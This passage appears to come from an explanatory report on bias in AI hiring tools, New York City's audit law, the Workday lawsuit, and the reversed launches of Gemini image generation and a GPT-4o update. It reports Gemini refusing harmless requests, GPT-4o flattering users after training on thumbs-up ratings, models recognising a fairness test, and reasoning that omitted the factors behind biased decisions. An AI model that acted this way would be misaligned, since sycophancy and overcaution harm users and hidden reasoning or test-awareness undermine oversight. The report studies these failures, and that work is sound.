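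gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If the model favored neither set of names, the 1,396 split pairs would divide into about 698 each way, and chance would seldom move either number by more than 37. The actual number for White names was 255 above 698.

The effect of a gap this size depends on the share of applicants the employer accepts. The impact ratio would be 0.96 if half of the White-named applicants passed, but 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold, if only a tenth did.

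### Older models and conflicting results

An early study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers added 120 different first names to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and treated the closest 10 percent as selected. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names did better than women's in 51.9 percent and worse in 11.1 percent. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test that compared the two. These percentages count how often a gap appeared and don't measure its size.

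Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite pattern that same year. They made eight versions of each of 801 teaching applications, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and gave them to eight chatbot-style models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones.

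*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT gave scores from 0 to 100 to résumés with randomly assigned names. The experiment covered about 361,000 résumés, and GPT gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

Gao and colleagues think the age of the model explains much of the disagreement. They ran their test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, five of which are shown in the table. A positive number means the model accepted White or male names more often, and a negative number means it accepted Black or female names more often.

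| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names over White names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models past neutrality and then back towards it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that in a separate test by Rozado, nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions.

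The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a single model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured minorities and women. They gave it whole applications, including interview transcripts, and asked for a summary and a rating, whereas Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and asked for one word. How the tester asks the question may therefore matter as much as the model's age.

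### Bias that appears in a realistic setting

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed how much the setting can matter. In a simple first test, models read real résumés under different names, with one of four instructions not to discriminate. The gaps between names were close to zero, as in earlier studies.

The researchers then kept the instructions against discrimination but added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White applicants and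 women over men.

The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter would not have found the bias by reading it.

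Karvonen and Marks added ordinary details until something failed, as a red team would. But their tests left out the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would almost certainly supply, so the gaps may differ in size in actual hiring.

### The newest tests

Tests of more recent models have found smaller differences between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, accepted or ranked people for hiring, lending and medical triage, and only the people's names indicated their race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring decision, the models accepted Black-named applicants 0.2 percentage points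 less often than White-named ones, with a plausible range from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often.

This is encouraging, but Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each subject and very short instructions. They did not add the kind of company details that revealed the gaps in 2025, so their result does not show that newer models would pass that test.

In November, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, reported on four open models and 14 jobs in India. They compared surnames of historically disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference overall, but some individual scores diverged. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for a full set of qualifications, but when the researchers removed two qualifications, the scores fell to 55 and 78. Other pairs diverged in the opposite direction. The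 researchers picked these examples afterwards, so they are not typical, but they show how an average difference of zero can hide errors that deny individual applicants an interview.

Gao and colleagues' data show the same thing on a larger scale. With Llama-3.1-8B, changing the name reversed the decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, although the net gap was only 3 points. Most of those reversals cancelled out in the average, but they were still arbitrary for the applicants.

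### Why the direction of bias differs

A model can favour a group in one decision and disfavour it in another. Keita and colleagues gave five older models 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each and asked them to estimate a salary. All five gave higher estimates for men, by 1 to 3 percent. For GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the average difference was $899. Most models in Gao and colleagues' study were more likely to select women for interviews. The same tool might select more women for interviews and recommend offering them lower salaries.

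Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their test to check for the same reversal elsewhere and did not find it. They had enough data to rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

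When models compare applicants directly, the order in which the applicants appear can distort the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, the first on the list gained an average of 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger effect in the other direction. All four of their models chose the better of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose the better résumé less than half the time when it came first. If a tester always put the White-named applicant first, the effect of order could look like racial bias or hide it.

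Besides race, a name may suggest an applicant's education, income or citizenship, and some names appear far more often than others in models' training data. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as their Black names, to match the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent. The equally common names are better for separating the effect of race from that of rarity, though the original set is closer to a real pool of applicants.

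Models may also fail to detect the signal. Keita and colleagues added memberships and other clues to the names, then asked four models to identify each applicant's group. The models identified Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab applicants almost every time but White applicants in only 8 percent of cases, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A test that compares Black and White applicants may therefore be comparing applicants whose group the model detects with applicants it doesn't assign to any group.

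**The wording of the résumé.** In the main test by Keita and colleagues, the résumés also contained stereotypical descriptions, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. The researchers used 300 résumés to separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the gender markers (name, title and pronouns). Where the markers had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the whole gap to gender, although a real applicant who describes herself as empathetic would still be disadvantaged.

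Vohra and Ravikiran gave language models one application under four names and asked for a ranking, with ties allowed. The models always ranked the four as tied. When asked what the request was for, they answered in 89 percent of cases that it was a test of fairness or bias, without being prompted with that possibility. They may have declared ties because they detected the test, or only because the applications were otherwise the same, since they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Either way, the ranking doesn't show how the models would treat applicants who differ in quality. The researchers therefore spread the names across stronger and weaker applications, so that no single request looked like a test, and compared the groups over many requests.

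### What recruiters do with the advice

Most employers say a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim, Caliskan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, tested whether this protects applicants. They recruited 575 people online and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by the 528 who provided usable data. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, included to check that participants were paying attention.

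The AI recommendations were simulated, which let the researchers set the bias. Without recommendations, participants chose a White majority for high-status jobs 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the researchers set a milder bias to match the behaviour of real embedding models, human review made almost no difference. The AI favoured White candidates about 74 percent of the time, and participants did so 75 percent of the time.

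Distrusting the AI's advice gave participants only limited protection from its influence. When the AI recommended against White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without AI.

The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters would follow such advice. Most participants were not experienced recruiters, and because the main candidates were equally qualified, they lost nothing by accepting a recommendation. They also had to favour one group slightly, because three places cannot be divided equally between two groups. The experiment does show that human review can fail in close cases, where a small bias in the tool is most likely to decide who gets the interview, but it does not show whether people would reject a better candidate on an AI's recommendation.

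A model can also influence a recruiter without making an explicit recommendation. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gives examples of résumé summaries that models wrote for the same candidate under different names. In one version, GPT-4o-mini mentioned project management and system implementation and called the background "diverse". In another, it left out both skills and mentioned user consultation instead. These examples are extreme, but a recruiter who read only the second summary would not know about the two omitted skills.

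### Attempts to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. This worked in Karvonen and Marks's simple test but failed once they added company details. When Gaebler and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, the differences persisted. When Keita and colleagues described the model as a senior expert with fairness training, the salary gap grew in some models and shrank in others. An employer can still include such an instruction, which costs nothing, but cannot rely on it without testing.

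Removing names from résumés takes away the strongest signal of race and gender but leaves many others. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often contained words like "volunteered" and men's more often contained words like "competed". Karvonen and Marks removed the names but added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one of similar standing. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Prestige or location might explain part of the gap, but an adjustment aimed only at race and gender greatly reduced it.

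An employer that removes names has to remove them from every résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored the same résumé differently depending on whether it had a name. A version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, male or female, while a version of Claude scored a well-qualified candidate higher when it had one.

That successful adjustment changed the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and treated the difference between the two averages as the model's direction for race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, their software moved its numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages along one direction were 3 and −1,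 for example, the software would move every résumé to 1.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point for two of the four models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. It is the most effective remedy in these studies, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers. The researchers could apply it to open models, but an employer that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to apply it.

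### What an employer could test before switching a tool on

The employer should test the tool as its recruiters will use it, with the same model, instructions, job descriptions and company details. A published result for the same model is a poor substitute because the direction of bias changes easily.

The first check is whether the tool can distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones, because a tool that shortlists everyone would pass a correspondence test. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the applicant every time. When the researchers prompted the models to check each qualification separately, the proportion of missing qualifications detected ranged from 26 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

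The employer can then run its own correspondence test, but it needs enough pairs to detect a gap. With 200 pairs, the number of trials Twitter used for each comparison of its photo crop, a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would give different answers in only about 12. A typical result would be 8 to 4 in favour of White names, and a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in five even if the model favoured neither group. The employer would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point gap, and about 4,500 for a gap half that size. The test should cover borderline applicants in particular, because a name is unlikely to change the decision on someone who is clearly suitable or unsuitable.

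If the tool compares candidates, the employer should run every comparison in more than one order. It should also vary signals other than names, such as colleges and memberships, and compare any summaries the tool writes as well as its decisions. The employer can check the test itself by planting a small bias in some of the results and seeing whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings and recovered a large planted bias accurately, but they could not reliably distinguish the smallest planted biases from zero.

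The employer should also test its recruiters before the launch. It could give them fictitious applications with recommendations that are sometimes wrong, including some that favour a weaker candidate, and count how often they disagree with the recommendations. If they almost never do, the employer should assess the risk as if the tool made the final decisions. It will also have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor replaces the model, since GPT-3.5-turbo and its successor GPT-4o-mini favoured opposite groups on the same applications.

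## New York City's bias audit law and the Workday lawsuit

No law required pymetrics or HireVue to commission an audit. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools before using them, and to publish the results. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers have published few audits, partly because they decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Job applicants are suing Workday, which makes hiring software, in a federal case about tools and kinds of discrimination that the city's law doesn't cover.

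### What an employer has to do

The employer first decides whether its software is an "automated employment decision tool". The software must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other simple output about a candidate. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) says in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) that a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight.

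The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that using a tool to search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply requires no audit. Amazon's abandoned model searched the web for candidates, a use that would have required no audit.

If the law applies, an independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, but doesn't need the city's approval. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects each group, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The calculations cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so they would reveal a gap affecting only Black women, which the pymetrics audit could not have found.

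For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The published ratio can miss a gap that appears only when an employer is more selective, as can pymetrics' tests at fixed cutoffs.

Auditors normally use records of real applicants. An employer that has never used the tool has no such records, so it may rely on other employers' records or on test data, for which DCWP sets no standards. As a result, the audit before first use, the closest to a pre-launch test, may provide little evidence of how the tool will treat that employer's applicants.

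The employer must then post the audit's date, data source, selection or scoring rates and impact ratios on its website. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but this law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

### Publication without a pass mark

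Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP's rule gives the example of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

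New York City's bias audit law relies on publicity. In theory, applicants avoid employers with bad audit results, and employers demand fairer tools from vendors. Both effects depend on applicants finding and understanding the audits.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the first condition about four months after enforcement began. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job-seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and asking employers for corrections, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers with openings in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

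These numbers are low, but they don't show what share of employers are breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might be breaking it, but might also use no such tool or have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist its decisions. Two employers could use identical software and reach different conclusions, depending on how much weight their recruiters give it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

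Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That employer changed its behaviour because of the law, but a count of published audits would miss the change.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the study began, one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

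Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. These audits are probably not a fair sample, since auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a later and larger collection of 116 audits, published by early November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. The 53 percent is a share of audits, whereas the earlier finding counts individual ratios, so the two are closer than they appear. A full audit covers 23 groups and combinations. If 3 percent of ratios were that low at random, about half of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

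### How pooled data can hide a problem

Employers that use the same tool may combine their records in one audit, and each employer that contributed data may rely on the result. Suppose ten employers each have 200 male and 200 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool passes half of each group. The tenth uses a different cutoff, and 100 men but only 50 women pass, so women pass at half the rate of men, a ratio of 0.5. In the combined data, 1,000 of 2,000 men and 950 of 2,000 women pass, so the tenth employer can post a ratio of 0.95.

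Readers usually can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. They think the reports probably relied on the same analyses, which the rules may well permit. An applicant to JetBlue would still learn little from its report about how JetBlue used the tool.

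Test data can be even less informative. In some audits that used it, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit tested only the arithmetic, not the tool.

Another problem is that auditors leave applicants who don't state their sex or race out of the ratios, and 83 percent of the audits had some. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but 20 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for each group in turn and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing data. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell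 to 28 percent.

### The auditors' view

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Most of the auditors approved of the law's purpose but did not think it worked well. The auditors' first difficulty was often that clients asked whether they needed an audit.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but vendors often hold the records, and it does not require them to share them with employers or auditors. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. The rules forbid auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said the practice continued. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

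An auditor also pointed out that choosing favourable records would be easy because the city gives little guidance on sampling. Nobody interviewed admitted to doing so. But because the employer pays for the audit and can decline to publish it, a dishonest auditor would face little risk of being caught.

The interviews did reveal some benefits. The audits gave some companies their first single document describing an AI system and led staff outside the technical teams to discuss how the company should use it. One interviewee called the law "the first pancake", which is always bad but makes the later ones better.

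### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP has mostly waited for complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head told the City Council that the agency had received few, that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

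People who wanted to complain had trouble doing so. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York State's chief financial officer, published an audit of the first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

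DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. All 32 were on lists of employers that had posted audits, so neither review covered employers that had posted none.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It refused to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect stricter enforcement. That may happen for employers that publish audit results, but DCWP's refusals leave those that publish nothing at little risk of enforcement.

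### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors. Derek Mobley sued one, Workday, in 2023, claiming that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He said that employers had rejected all of the more than 100 applications he had made through Workday's platform.

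US employment discrimination law mainly concerns employers, and Workday does not hire the applicants. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it. In July 2024 it allowed the case to proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an employer's "agent", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The court reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, did not just apply employers' criteria "in a rote way" but was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, as quoted in Fennemore's *A New Storm for Employers May Be Forming in the California Sunshine*. The ruling established that a vendor can be liable, but it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, because a court assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

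On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which is like a class action except that people must opt in. Four other plaintiffs over 40 had joined Mobley. They said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

Workday objected that employers chose whether to use its AI features and that the effects could vary from one employer to another. The judge answered that the collective included only people whose applications the features had evaluated. She also held that variation did not defeat a claim about a single policy with an overall discriminatory effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Their shared injury was having to compete on unequal terms, whether or not each would have got the job (CDF Labor Law, 2025). Mobley had to meet only a low standard of proof for this preliminary step.

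In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law because its headquarters are there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The plaintiffs also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

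Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The three disputed features came from two companies, and each customer switches them on and configures them separately. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

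That last comparison weakens the plaintiffs' accounts as evidence but doesn't show that the tools are fair. Most applications fail at every employer, so rejections alone are little evidence of bias. A better test would be whether the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants is wider at employers that had switched the features on.

The plaintiffs can't easily make that comparison either. Workday says that their expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contained no ages, and that the expert offered no opinion on causation. A correspondence test could avoid the problem of missing ages. If the expert could run the software, they could submit pairs of résumés that differed only in graduation dates and similar signs of age, and check whether it scored older applicants lower. The results would apply only to the features and settings tested, which might help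 Workday argue that the claims are too varied for a single case.

### What a lawsuit can reach

The lawsuit covers age and disability, which Local Law 144's audits omit. It is also against the vendor, whose design choices can affect applicants at thousands of employers. Workday cannot end the case by deciding that its software falls outside a city's definition. One disputed feature, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters to consider, which probably doesn't require an audit in New York.

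A court can also order a company to hand over internal records, and can award damages or require changes if the plaintiffs win. An auditor under Local Law 144 depends on what the employer and vendor agree to provide, and the employer can publish a bad result without fixing anything.

But the lawsuit is slow. By the March hearing it will be about four years old, and the judge will be deciding who may sue together rather than whether the software discriminates. If she breaks up the collective, its members may have to sue separately, which few could afford. Even a crude audit can at least produce a number before the tool rejects anyone.

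The two approaches also conflict. The threat of a lawsuit gives employers a reason to test their tools but discourages them from publishing what they find. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish audits under a local law. Full immunity would be too generous, since it would protect an employer that found a serious gap, published it and did nothing. A court could instead count careful testing and prompt repairs in the employer's favour.

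Some newer state laws move in that direction. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will let courts consider such testing, but it requires employers only to notify applicants, not to commission audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to disclose its use, though the state has postponed its detailed rules on notices. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but delayed it the next year, before it took effect. The EU's AI Act, also broader, was originally due to apply its duties for hiring tools from August 2026, but in November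 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027.

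## Launches reversed after release: Gemini's images and OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Companies usually decide in private whether to launch a product and seldom explain how they weighed their own test results, but Google and OpenAI each published an explanation after reversing a launch. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's account is more revealing because some of its testers had sensed a problem before the launch.

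### Gemini's images of people

Google had held back its image generator Imagen in 2022, when it still favoured lighter skin. Gemini's image feature used a later version, Imagen 2, and Google tuned the feature to show a range of people. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's reasons in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

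The tuning also affected requests where showing a range of people made no sense. Gizmodo (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. The pictures spread widely online, and Google paused all image generation of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

Raghavan said that the tuning had failed to account for requests that should clearly not produce a range of people, and that the model had "over time" become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Pichai, told staff that the bias was "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming (Michigan Public, 2024). Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but he did not describe the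 tests Google had run before the launch or say whether anyone had warned of the problem.

### Testing for too much as well as too little

Gemini could easily have passed a test designed to catch Imagen's old fault. A tester might ask for 1,000 pictures of doctors, footballers and people walking dogs, and fail the system if more than a set share show light-skinned people. A system that varies ethnicity regardless of the request would do very well on this test, but would also draw a Black Viking when asked for a Viking. The test sets no minimum share of light-skinned people and includes no requests for which variety is wrong.

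Demographic parity would not have helped. A set of images showing equal numbers of Nazi soldiers from every ethnic group satisfies parity, but it misrepresents who served a regime built on racial persecution. Yee and colleagues had made the same objection to parity for Twitter's photo crop.

Testers could have found the fault easily by requesting historical images. If only one such request in ten had produced a false image, 30 requests would have had about a 96 percent chance of producing at least one. Twitter's first cropping test had too few trials, but a tester who asked Gemini only for doctors and dog-walkers could have run a million trials without finding the fault, because none of them would have requested a historical figure.

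Testers need to count refusals separately from inaccurate pictures. Suppose a tester asks 100 times for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, and the system refuses 60 times and draws 40 correct pictures. Checking only the pictures would miss the refusals. A tester could detect them with a correspondence test, repeating each request with a different ethnicity and comparing the refusal rates. The tester would also have to repeat the test on the final version, because Raghavan wrote that the model became too cautious "over time", so it may have passed an early check.

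Vikings are an easy case because almost everyone agrees on the right answer. Pictures of "a nurse" or "a chief executive" are harder. They could follow the actual make-up of the profession, which would reproduce its inequalities, or show an even mix, which would misrepresent that make-up. An ethics red team can't settle this by testing, so Google would have to choose a standard first.

### The GPT-4o update

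OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI saw a risk to mental health, particularly because many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so they could come to harm through ordinary use.

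The problem came partly from how OpenAI trained the update. In one stage of training, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

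OpenAI described four kinds of check before a release:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects like suicide and health | No problem reported |
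| Small A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but like security testing, they mostly looked for harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and did not say whether it had red-teamed this update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle.

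OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but neither had led to a test that a new version had to pass. The company also did not ask the expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some of them worried about the change in the model's tone and style but did not identify what was wrong.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, despite good evaluations and a favourable A/B test. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

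### Why the testers' warning lost

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted thumbs-up ratings in the test as evidence that the model was good. A sycophantic model would be expected to do well in both. In its first explanation, which a user quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may give a high rating to an answer that praises their plan to quit their job, then regret quitting a month later.

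The testers' warning was also hard to act on. "Slightly off" didn't identify the harm, how many people it affected or what would fix it, whereas a favourable A/B result has an obvious next step. A manager who launches on the basis of good figures can cite them if things go wrong, but may never be able to show that delaying a launch on a hunch prevented anything.

Experts are often uneasy about harmless changes, which is a reasonable argument for discounting such warnings. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. Of 1,000 updates, they would flag 40 faulty ones and 190 sound ones, so about one flagged update in six would be faulty. That is too low to justify cancelling every flagged update, but it is more than three times the usual risk.

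A good A/B result should lower the estimated chance that an update is faulty only if faulty updates are less likely than sound ones to please users. This is true of most faults, such as wrong answers or slow responses, but probably not of sycophancy. OpenAI therefore should not have been reassured about the fault its testers were sensing by the A/B result that led it to launch.

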